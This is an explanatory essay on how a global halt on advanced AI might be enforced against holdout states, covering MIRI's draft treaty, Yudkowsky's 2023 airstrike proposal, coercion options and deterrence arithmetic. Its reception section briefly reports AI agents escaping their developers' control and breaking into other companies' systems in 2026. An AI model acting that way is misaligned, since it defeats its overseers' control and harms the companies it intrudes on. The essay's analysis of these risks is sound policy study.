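# Enforcing a Global AI Halt Against States That Refuse

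## Global AI halts, holdout states and the steps of coercion

A global AI halt is an agreement under which states stop AI development beyond a set limit and try to stop everyone else from passing it. People who want one mostly fear superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and doubt that its builders could control it. No halt exists as of December 2026. Any attempt at one would face holdout states, meaning states that leave the agreement, secretly break it, or refuse to join. Other governments could protest, cut off a holdout's trade, sabotage its computers or bomb them, or they could let it carry on. Most precedents come from nuclear weapons, because governments have dealt with several kinds of refusal since the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968.

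### What a halt would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty shows what rules a halt might contain. The main limits apply to training runs, the computations that produce AI models, and are measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Below 10²² FLOP, a developer could train a model without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to report the run and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anything larger would be illegal. Post-training, the further training after a model's first and largest run, would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4, so new models would have to be trained with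 far less computation than ones the public has used for years.

Software is hard to monitor, so the draft focuses on compute, the chips and computing capacity that AI needs. Compute is measured in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Owners of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it into a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own one. Regulators would also track new chips from the factory onward, which is easier because few companies control the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most important machines come from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

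Signatories would also ban or supervise research on more efficient chips and on ways to train general-purpose models with less compute, because such advances let a small cluster do what once took a large one. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses of AI would stay legal.

A different halt could set its limit elsewhere, for instance at the size of the largest models now in use. A low limit leaves a wide margin before models become dangerous, but enforcement then has to cover the many more governments and companies able to exceed it.

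### The single-project premise

Most treaties can work even if some states refuse to join. If countries responsible for nine-tenths of greenhouse gas emissions cut them, the climate warms less, whatever the rest do. The NPT has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons even though several nuclear-armed states are not parties to it.

Supporters of an AI halt think their case is different because one project anywhere could cause a worldwide catastrophe. MIRI holds a strong form of this view, that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

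The case for pursuing every holdout depends on a high probability that any one superintelligence project would end in global catastrophe. Suppose that *n* projects reach superintelligence and that each has an independent chance *p* of ending in catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a halt stops nine of ten projects and *p* is 90 percent, the danger falls from near certainty to 90 percent, and the halt has achieved very little. If *p* is 1 percent, the danger falls from about 9.6 percent to 1 percent, and the halt has removed most of it without action against the last holdout. People who put *p* low can therefore accept an imperfect agreement or none.

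Many analysts of great-power politics do not assume a high *p*. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats loss of control as one of five ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) could alter the balance between the United States and China. The others include economic growth and new weapons. CNAS defines AGI as AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks, and its analysts doubt that AGI would automatically bring its owner geopolitical dominance. If they are right, a holdout has less to gain from AGI than it may think, and its rivals have less reason to fear it.

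A government that fully believed the premise would not want to build superintelligence, since its own people would die with everyone else's. A holdout is more likely to reject the premise, trust its own engineers to keep control, or suspect that a rival is cheating and fear falling behind. Evidence might persuade a skeptical government and inspections might reassure a fearful one, but neither would do much to sway a government that expects to build superintelligence first and control it.

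### Four kinds of holdout

Some states would never join a treaty halting AI. India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their 1998 nuclear tests did not violate it. A state that stays out of an AI treaty likewise has no obligations under it and need not admit inspectors. Members can offer it reasons to sign, such as access to approved AI services, or deny it chips. MIRI's draft does not require signatories to impose the ban on outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

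A member that withdraws is a different problem, because it may have used its years of membership to build up skills and hardware. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The NPT requires only three months' notice. MIRI's draft would require twelve, during which the departing state would have to cooperate while the others made sure it could not go on to build ASI. This would suit a government leaving in good faith, but one leaving to build ASI would have every reason to obstruct, and the other members would have the notice period to decide how to respond.

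If a member cheats in secret, other states have to detect it before they can apply pressure. Iraq belonged to the NPT throughout the 1980s while it worked covertly on enriching uranium, and inspectors grasped the scale of the effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. To catch secret cheating, the MIRI draft provides for short-notice "challenge" inspections, protected channels for whistleblowers, and a commitment by the United States and China to keep watch with their own intelligence services. Diplomats call a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception, "national technical means." Finding evidence may not be enough, because the accuser also has to convince other governments, often without revealing how it knows.

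A nuclear-armed great power could refuse in any of these ways, but it is a separate case because it can answer force with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons program in breach of it, and no other state responded with force. The problem is worse for AI because a halt would mean little without the United States and China, which are also the most likely great-power holdouts. MIRI's draft begins as an agreement between these two countries, with an Executive Council on which they act by unanimous consent. The council could coordinate pressure on a third country but could hardly order measures against one of its own members. CNAS advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, but the recommendation is meant to protect the American position, not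 to bring about a halt.

### The steps of coercion

Governments that want to change a holdout's behavior have a range of means, which form a rough order of severity.

1. Diplomatic pressure: public accusations, expulsions of diplomats, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council.
2. Trade denial and sanctions: refusing to sell the holdout chips or chip-making machines, then freezing its assets or restricting its wider trade.
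3. Cyberattack and covert sabotage: damaging software, hardware or power supplies while hiding who did it, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010.
4. Seizure: taking chips or equipment by force, whether from a ship at sea or in a raid on a facility.
5. Air strikes: destroying data centers, chip factories or the power plants that feed them.
6. War: a sustained campaign, possibly with an invasion, to disarm the state or replace its government.

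Article XII of MIRI's draft, on Protective Actions, lets signatories respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build ASI with measures ranging from visa bans and trade restrictions to, in extreme cases, targeted cyber or military action. These steps differ in severity, but states need not take them in order. Impounding smuggled chips in one's own port is much milder than sabotage, yet a government in a hurry could go straight to an air strike. The holdout can also escalate the conflict by retaliating against sanctions with a cyberattack or treating a cyberattack as an act of war.

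The milder steps already exist as ordinary policy, though for other purposes. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US wants to stay ahead of China and has not asked it to stop developing AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same report that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy, Nvidia's H200s, because China was trying to build its own. A country that learns to make its own chips is harder to coerce later by cutting off trade.

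### Deterrence, prevention and breakout

Coercion works best when the threat alone is enough. Strategists distinguish two ways of discouraging an act in advance. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, so a government that expects saboteurs to ruin its training run may never start one. Deterrence by punishment threatens severe consequences, so the same government may hold back because it expects an embargo that would wreck its economy. Under the single-project premise, punishment has a weakness, since an embargo imposed after someone has built superintelligence comes too late to help. A government that expected superintelligence to make it invulnerable might also doubt that anyone could still punish it.

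States use preemptive force to stop an attack that is about to happen, and preventive force to stop a danger that may arise later. The standard example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians dispute how close an Egyptian attack was. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, since it came years before Iraq could have had a bomb. MIRI writes of states acting "preemptively" against ASI projects, but by the usual definitions, bombing a half-built data center would be preventive, and only a strike on a project close to success would come near to preemption. Preventive force is much harder to justify under international law.

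Breakout time is the time a state needs to reach a forbidden capability once it starts, openly or secretly. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that country about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. For AI, breakout time depends heavily on how many chips a state already holds. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in training. At this rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft, and 16,000 would need about two days. Crossing that ceiling is a long way from building superintelligence, and nobody knows how long the rest would take. But MIRI's draft calls for monitoring chips before anyone misuses them because a state with large data centers could break the rules within days, while sanctions take months or years to hurt.

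### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have begun to discuss the risks of advanced AI but not to negotiate a halt. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a line of communication for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the line, or what each side would tell the other. The "super intelligence" in the dialogue's name is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general and does not mean ASI.

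Before the two leaders met again in November, Bessent said the countries would keep competing while they shared testing methods and set up the alert channel, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Bessent said afterward that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. None of this limits what either country may train. MIRI imagines a path to a treaty in which secure channels between officials come early. Advance notice of large training runs, jointly tested verification methods and binding limits would all have to follow before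 the signatories turned to the remaining holdouts.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks at a summit in Barbados on November 23. He wanted states to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In the UN's own account, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he asked states to "begin discussions" on shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He said the aim was not to stop innovation, but that AI models cannot evolve faster than the capacity to control their safety. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will inherit the proposal.

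Also at the summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before they gain access to markets, which would be a mild form of trade denial. Guterres noted at the same summit that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Under a global halt, those governments would be asked to accept rules that two powers had largely written.

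### Four positions

Some supporters of a halt believe it would fail without force behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, popularized this view in a 2023 TIME article that proposed bombing rogue data centers, and MIRI's draft treaty puts it in legal form. Other supporters expect to need little force because they think most governments would come to want a halt for their own safety. A separate school would rely on rivalry through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Opponents cite the need for force as a reason to reject a halt altogether, since a war to enforce it could itself be catastrophic.

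Part of the disagreement is over *p*, the chance that a single project ends in disaster, and much of the rest is over what coercion can do. If sanctions reliably change what holdouts do, the advocates of force lose their main argument. If a state can hide a training facility, neither a treaty nor a threat of sabotage will restrain it. Sabotage and air strikes are useful only for the delay they cause, and people disagree about how long that delay would be and whether the target would respond with a wider war. They also disagree about whether anyone may lawfully use force against a state that has attacked no one, and about who would have the standing to decide.

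## The 2023 proposal to bomb rogue data centers

The public argument over using force to stop AI began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter that did not mention force. Dated March 22, it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium, but the letter had no provision for a country that refused to stop. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

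Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the call for a six-month pause, although Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed it. In an article for TIME on March 29, Yudkowsky wrote that he respected the signatories and that six months would be better than nothing, but that they were asking for far too little. He expected superhuman AI built under present conditions to kill everyone, and thought that learning to build it safely could easily take thirty years.

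### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and cap the computing power allowed for any training run. They would lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would also track every GPU sold and make agreements to stop the forbidden work from moving abroad. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and never on text from the internet, but said he would drop the exception if it complicated matters.

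Two sentences about enforcement drew most of the attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wrote that governments should state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

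Yudkowsky proposed a strike only under an agreement that did not exist. He was not asking anyone to bomb a data center in 2023, when every large cluster in the world was legal. But he did not say how large a cluster would have to be to justify a strike, or how certain the intelligence would have to be.

The article came up at the White House press briefing the next day, without any mention of air strikes. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter first asked whether the government would regulate AI as the open letter urged. He then quoted an expert from MIRI who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die," and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the reporter as its own Peter Doocy and the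 expert as Yudkowsky. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and repeated that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy also asked about machines becoming self-aware, but not about what a government should do to a country that refused to stop.

### Nuclear first use and violence by individuals

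The only attack Yudkowsky's article proposed was an air strike, and he wanted allies to accept the risk that the other side would retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some press coverage got this wrong. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching advanced AI, but he had proposed no such threat.

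Yudkowsky clarified his position on March 31, in a note later added to copies of the article. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a data center that might kill everyone, the allies should destroy it, even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The original wording supports his account, but it was easy to misread because he mentioned a nuclear exchange twice in one sentence, just after a passage about air strikes. VICE's headline was closer to his text than its opening paragraphs were, since someone who puts preventing extinction ahead of preventing nuclear war does consider nuclear war the lesser disaster.

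Other critics read the proposal as a call for individuals to attack AI companies. Yudkowsky had written only about action by governments, and he rejected the charge at once. Some critics then argued that anyone who truly expected extinction would resort to violence, so he must be either insincere or dangerous. He gave his fullest answer in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he argued that such attacks could not work. AI companies want more chips than Nvidia can make, he wrote, so if one company were ruined, others would buy its share. Other researchers would soon make any discovery that a missing colleague might have made. He also argued that a ban is useless unless it holds everywhere, which no individual can bring about.

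This is a good answer to the claim that his beliefs commit him to violence. It is a weaker answer to the worry that a frightened reader might turn violent anyway, but that worry applies to anyone who warns of extinction, whether or not they mention air strikes.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky complained that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters," words he never used. He is only partly right, because the phrase fairly describes an airstrike on a data center. But it leaves out that states would do the bombing to protect a ban already in force, and both details matter a great deal to someone worried about truck bombs. He recalled that TIME had given him one day to write the article, and he thought he had phrased that part carefully.

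### Announcing the strike in advance

Critics also asked why Yudkowsky had mentioned air strikes at all. He replied that people who propose a law or treaty should be honest about the force that backs it. In a note of March 30, 2023, he wrote that an effective treaty might mean sanctions that starve families, or a war that kills people outright, and that threatening such things is morally not very different from doing them. He said he had been frank about these harms so that opponents could argue honestly that the treaty was not worth them.

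Yudkowsky's other reason was strategic. Wars can start when one government fails to foresee what another will fight over, so a coalition that would bomb a data center should say so long before anyone builds one. In his 2023 example, the United States, Britain and China believe that a large Russian GPU cluster might kill their populations, while Russia believes they would back down if it threatened nuclear retaliation. Both sides could then stumble into a war that neither expected. He pointed out that this risk exists even if the cluster is harmless, because avoiding war depends on Russia correctly predicting what the allies will do.

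The historical examples are weaker than the logic. In 2023 he blamed both world wars on a lack of clarity. By 2026 he had narrowed this to Saddam Hussein's misjudgment before invading Kuwait in 1990 and one view of Germany's invasion of Poland, in which Hitler mistook polite British diplomatic language for weakness. But Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Hitler seems to have doubted British resolve more than he misunderstood the words. A warning helps only if the other government believes it. If the allies mean what they say about striking and Russia means what it says about retaliating, a clear announcement makes the conflict foreseeable but doesn't prevent it.

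### Attacking a country that never signed

A more serious objection was that the country under attack might not have broken any promise. Yudkowsky had compared his proposal to ordinary law, arguing that police use force against people who defy the law, yet few would call a supporter of taxation an advocate of violence. In the 2026 essay he added a test for lawful force: it is predictable, and people can avoid it by following known rules.

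The comparison works for a member of the agreement that cheats, but much less well for a country that never joined. Critics on the online forums where the article circulated said that attacking such a country would not be treaty enforcement. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never agreed to bomb the reactors of states that declined to join, and Israel, India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside it. Defenders of the article answered that a government openly building biological weapons would probably face force too, whether or not it had signed the convention against them. That is a guess, and the Soviet Union broke that convention without facing force.

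On March 31, Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance announcing its intention to strike an outsider would be "extraordinary." But he still saw a precedent in Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. He thought that without the attack, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

Historians dispute that effect, and Osirak is an awkward precedent for enforcing a treaty either way. Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bombed Iraq, which had, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Osirak is evidence that a government will sometimes destroy a facility it fears, but not that a group of states can make rules for everyone else and enforce them with airstrikes.

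Yudkowsky's case for striking outsiders rests on necessity. He wrote that the plan would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily, since one refusal would defeat it. A coalition willing to act against outsiders could survive even if Russia never joined. This argument holds if a single project anywhere would kill everyone. To someone who doubts that premise, the proposal is a group of powerful states claiming the right to bomb a country that has neither attacked anyone nor agreed to the halt. Announcing the strike in advance would make it predictable and let the target avoid it by complying, but the target still would not have consented. Whether international law could allow such a strike without consent is a separate question.

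Alongside its mistake, VICE had raised the real objection that a strike could start a war. Its writer thought the United States and China were the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centers, and could not imagine Washington answering a strike on San Antonio with anything less than the full force of its military. Yudkowsky never denied this risk. No clarification could have settled the disagreement, because he thought the risk worth taking and the writer, who considered nuclear weapons a real danger and murderous AI a fantasy, did not.

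### The 2025 book and its draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. They imagined the leading powers agreeing to a halt while another nuclear-armed country began building a forbidden data center. They wrote that the leading powers should tell that country the project frightens them and ask it not to build, then warn that they will destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional air strike if it goes ahead. This plan had more steps before the bombing than the 2023 proposal, and a gentler tone.

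*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book, put the idea into legal language. It acknowledged that its drafters were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. It already included a duty to assist or not impede measures against non-signatories, and MIRI kept that duty in its November 2025 draft. The clause binds only signatories, but it would still leave a non-signatory exposed, because any ally that had signed could no longer shield it.

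Other provisions went further, allowing only parties to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The drafters noted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not kept every outsider from getting nuclear weapons. They concluded that an outsider creating even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as "a mass thermonuclear exchange" and that signatories must treat it accordingly. They saw the tolerance of nuclear outsiders, which the critics of 2023 had cited as normal practice, as a weakness to correct.

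The draft also specified what Yudkowsky had left vague in TIME. Signatories were to assume that any AI development beyond the treaty's limits, if not approved by a new international agency, was aimed at superintelligence. Accusers in a dispute would not have to prove intent, which is hard to do from satellite images. The rule would also be very broad, since a government that trained a GPT-4-sized model for its tax office would fall under the same presumption as one racing to build superintelligence. A data center could count as a threat long before anyone had shown that it was one, whereas Yudkowsky's March 31 note had been about a data center that might kill everyone on Earth.

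The falling cap also remained. The agency's director-general could change the computing limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most matters by simple majority. None of the five would have a veto, whereas MIRI's November draft gives one to the United States and China, a change that makes it easier to imagine either country signing.

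### Reception of the book

The book was an instant bestseller, praised by people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. Yudkowsky had not become more willing to compromise. He told the New York Times that OpenAI's managers were worse than their rivals and some of Anthropic's employees were better, but that the law should shut them all down alike, as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*.

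A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, found the book's central thesis unproven. That is also a problem for the enforcement plan, since the case for bombing outsiders depends on the thesis. Later events have strengthened part of the thesis. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed to AI agents that escaped their developers' control and broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Such incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, as VICE's writer did in 2023, but they fall far short of showing that the first superintelligence would kill everyone.

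The proposal may have had some influence on milder policies. In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky recalled being asked about a plan to ban new data centers nationally until the country had sensible regulations. He answered that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center abroad. The plan's backers later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he thought his reply might have played a part. Refusing to sell chips to such countries puts pressure on holdouts without airstrikes.

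In the essay, he still supported air strikes. His example was North Korea, which he said had about 50 nuclear bombs. He argued that if it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, the United States and China should threaten to destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since its leaders probably know that this would end badly for them, but he would accept the risk. This is an easier case than the Russian one he used in 2023, and much easier than the one VICE raised, because the United States and China would be on the same side against a far weaker state.

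## The case that a halt must be backed by force

Yudkowsky's North Korean example assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to act together. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has tried to work out what they would agree to and why the agreement would need to be backed by force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full November draft and a commentary on each article. Team members have since defended it in essays.

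### From one builder to a threat of force

The argument starts from the single-project premise but does not depend on catastrophe being certain. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate global enforcement. That figure is a stronger reason for a halt than for a war. If ten projects each carried an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 65 percent, and stopping nine of them would cut it to 10 percent. Removing that remaining 10 percent would have to justify attacking the last holdout, even after allowing for the chance that the attack itself led to disaster.

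Proponents also argue that states that would like to stop will not do so if reckless ones can overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. In a later post about states outside the agreement, MIRI described how a halt could unravel. A government that thinks it can finish before anyone stops it may "dash for the finish line." Others would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the halt and race too. A credible threat of force therefore matters to the states that comply as well as to the would-be builder, because a member that expects nobody to stop cheaters has a reason to keep a secret data center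 in reserve.

Some leaders will also believe, wrongly in the drafters' view, that superintelligence would benefit them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) said that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would not give its owner an advantage. The drafters want force available for leaders who do not see this difference. But the threat then falls on the governments that the evidence has failed to persuade, and the evidence is not conclusive. Other states could not easily tell a deluded leader from one who has good engineers and reasonably disagrees.

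Supporters conclude that a treaty to halt AI is worth little unless its members can use force. They also expect the treaty to make force less likely. MIRI reasons that governments that grasped the danger might attack one another's AI projects even without a treaty, so a treaty should give them alternatives to try first, such as inspections and a procedure for settling disputes. This is plausible for governments that already fear the danger, but a government that doesn't would see the treaty as a new threat.

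### What the draft permits

The draft would require monitoring of training above 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴. The ban would rule out training models like DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and which anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. The draft also keeps the earlier version's presumption that unauthorized development over the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

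Article XI sets out what happens when one member accuses another. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. The drafters hoped these deadlines were short enough that members would wait for a ruling before using force.

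Article XII lets a member act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence or is about to try. The action has to be necessary and proportionate, and it should be a last resort. Members should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations." Almost any discovery of an illegal cluster would be time-sensitive, since a large one could pass the training ceiling within days, so the exception could easily apply in most cases.

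Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters, military strikes on AI hardware, and the disabling of other facilities that directly enable AI development. Members may not use them as a pretext for taking territory or resources, replacing a government, or pursuing wider military aims. They must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements," which gives an attacker considerable discretion.

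The attacking state must also publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, and commit to stopping once stated conditions are met. This requirement suits an air strike better than covert sabotage. The United States and Israel have never officially acknowledged Stuxnet, and a state that hoped to use the same malware twice would always have a security reason to withhold the statement.

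A Protective Action must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or loses the relevant chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The Executive Council reviews every such action and can penalize an attacker that acted unnecessarily, used too much force or hit the wrong target.

### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a state can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a condition that also appears in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the twelve-month notice period, it must either move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the Executive Council controls or approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it can no longer buy AI chips from members, and it can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence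 shows that it is working toward superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues worry about members leaving because the coalition would probably include the countries that hold most of the world's AI chips. They cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea for its 2006 nuclear test, as a precedent for pursuing a state after it leaves. They concede that the consequences did not stop North Korea. They also suggest creating a stronger barrier by putting important data centers in third countries that could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

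A much shorter notice period for withdrawal makes sense if members cannot count on force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommended four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. If an outsider acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and began to build a data center, a signatory held to a longer notice period could still be waiting to leave when the outsider caught up. Finke assumed that signatories might have no reliable way to prevent this, and that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

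MIRI's proposal deals with the same non-member state through Article XII. If members can't stop such a state, they need to be able to withdraw quickly, but that makes every member's commitment less dependable. Although Finke was not arguing for force, the four-month clause illustrates this weakness in a halt that isn't backed by it.

### Putting the threat in writing

Arms control treaties usually leave the use of force unstated, and Scher and colleagues accepted that their agreement could do the same. They chose to mention force explicitly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and, like Yudkowsky, think a threat works better when everyone knows about it in advance.

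The drafters also wanted to prevent the misuse of force, which is the better reason to include it in the treaty. A treaty that does not address force cannot forbid annexation or require an attacker to explain itself. One precedent in their commentary is the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Five years later, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and replaced its government. The draft's ban on regime change would not have physically prevented that invasion, but it would have put the invaders in breach of their own agreement.

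Even with the threat in writing, a holdout cannot be certain that any member will carry it out. Under Article XII of MIRI's draft, a member "may" take Protective Actions but does not have to, so every government could recognize a violation and leave the dangerous work of enforcement to someone else. The text of NATO's founding treaty goes further, committing each member to assist an ally under attack, though each decides what assistance to give.

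### When a threat deters

A simple model shows how much depends on that guess. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Let *d* be the chance that other states detect a forbidden project, and *s* the chance that they stop and punish a project they have detected. Let *C* be the cost of the punishment and *B* the benefit the builder expects from success. The builder then pays *C* with probability *d* × *s* and gains *B* the rest of the time. A government that compares the two will refrain when:

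*d* × *s* × *C* > (1 − *d* × *s*) × *B*

If *d* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.5, the chance of being caught and stopped is 0.4. The condition becomes 0.4*C* > 0.6*B*, so the penalty must be more than 1.5 times the benefit. Other values give very different results.

| Chance of detection (*d*) | Chance of stopping a detected project (*s*) | Combined chance (*d* × *s*) | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
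| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | More than 11.5 *B* |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | More than 1.5 *B* |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | More than 0.39 *B* |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | More than 0.11 *B* |

The case for force is largely a claim about *s*. Supporters think that a determined builder would often keep working despite diplomacy and sanctions, as in the table's top row, and that the option of destroying its data center would shift the situation to a lower row. But a nuclear-armed builder might believe that its enemies would never dare to attack, which would return *s* to near its top-row value whatever the treaty allowed.

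The condition fails when a government thinks *B* is enormous. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring permanent military dominance may see almost no limit to the benefit, but other states can take away only so much. The draft further reduces what they can take by ruling out regime change and permanent occupation, so a defeated builder would lose its chips and suffer under sanctions but could keep its government and territory. If *B* is 100 times *C*, the builder will refrain only when the chance of being caught and stopped is above 99 percent, which no intelligence service could promise.

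*B* also depends on how dangerous the leader believes superintelligence is. Suppose a leader thinks it has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, and that disaster would be as bad as success would be good. The attempt is still worth 80 percent as much as certain success. The expected benefit falls to zero, and a threat becomes unnecessary, only when the leader's estimate reaches 50 percent. Fear of a rival raises *B*, because the leader then compares success with defeat rather than with the present. Inspections that show the rival is complying would lower *B* again.

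Deterrence is also only part of the task. With the values in the second row, a builder that ignored the threat would succeed 60 percent of the time. Anyone who accepts the single-project premise should find that intolerable, however severe the builder's punishment when it failed.

### The parties as a defensive coalition

MIRI's essay *The Coalition* (2025), published in the same month as the draft, reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It argues that some powerful actors want the wealth and power that superintelligence seems to offer so badly that they "cannot be deterred," so states that want to survive must make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. This is hard to reconcile with the commentary on Article XII, which treats deterrence as the core of the agreement. The two are consistent only if the threat is meant for governments that can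 be deterred and the coalition is prepared to physically stop the rest.

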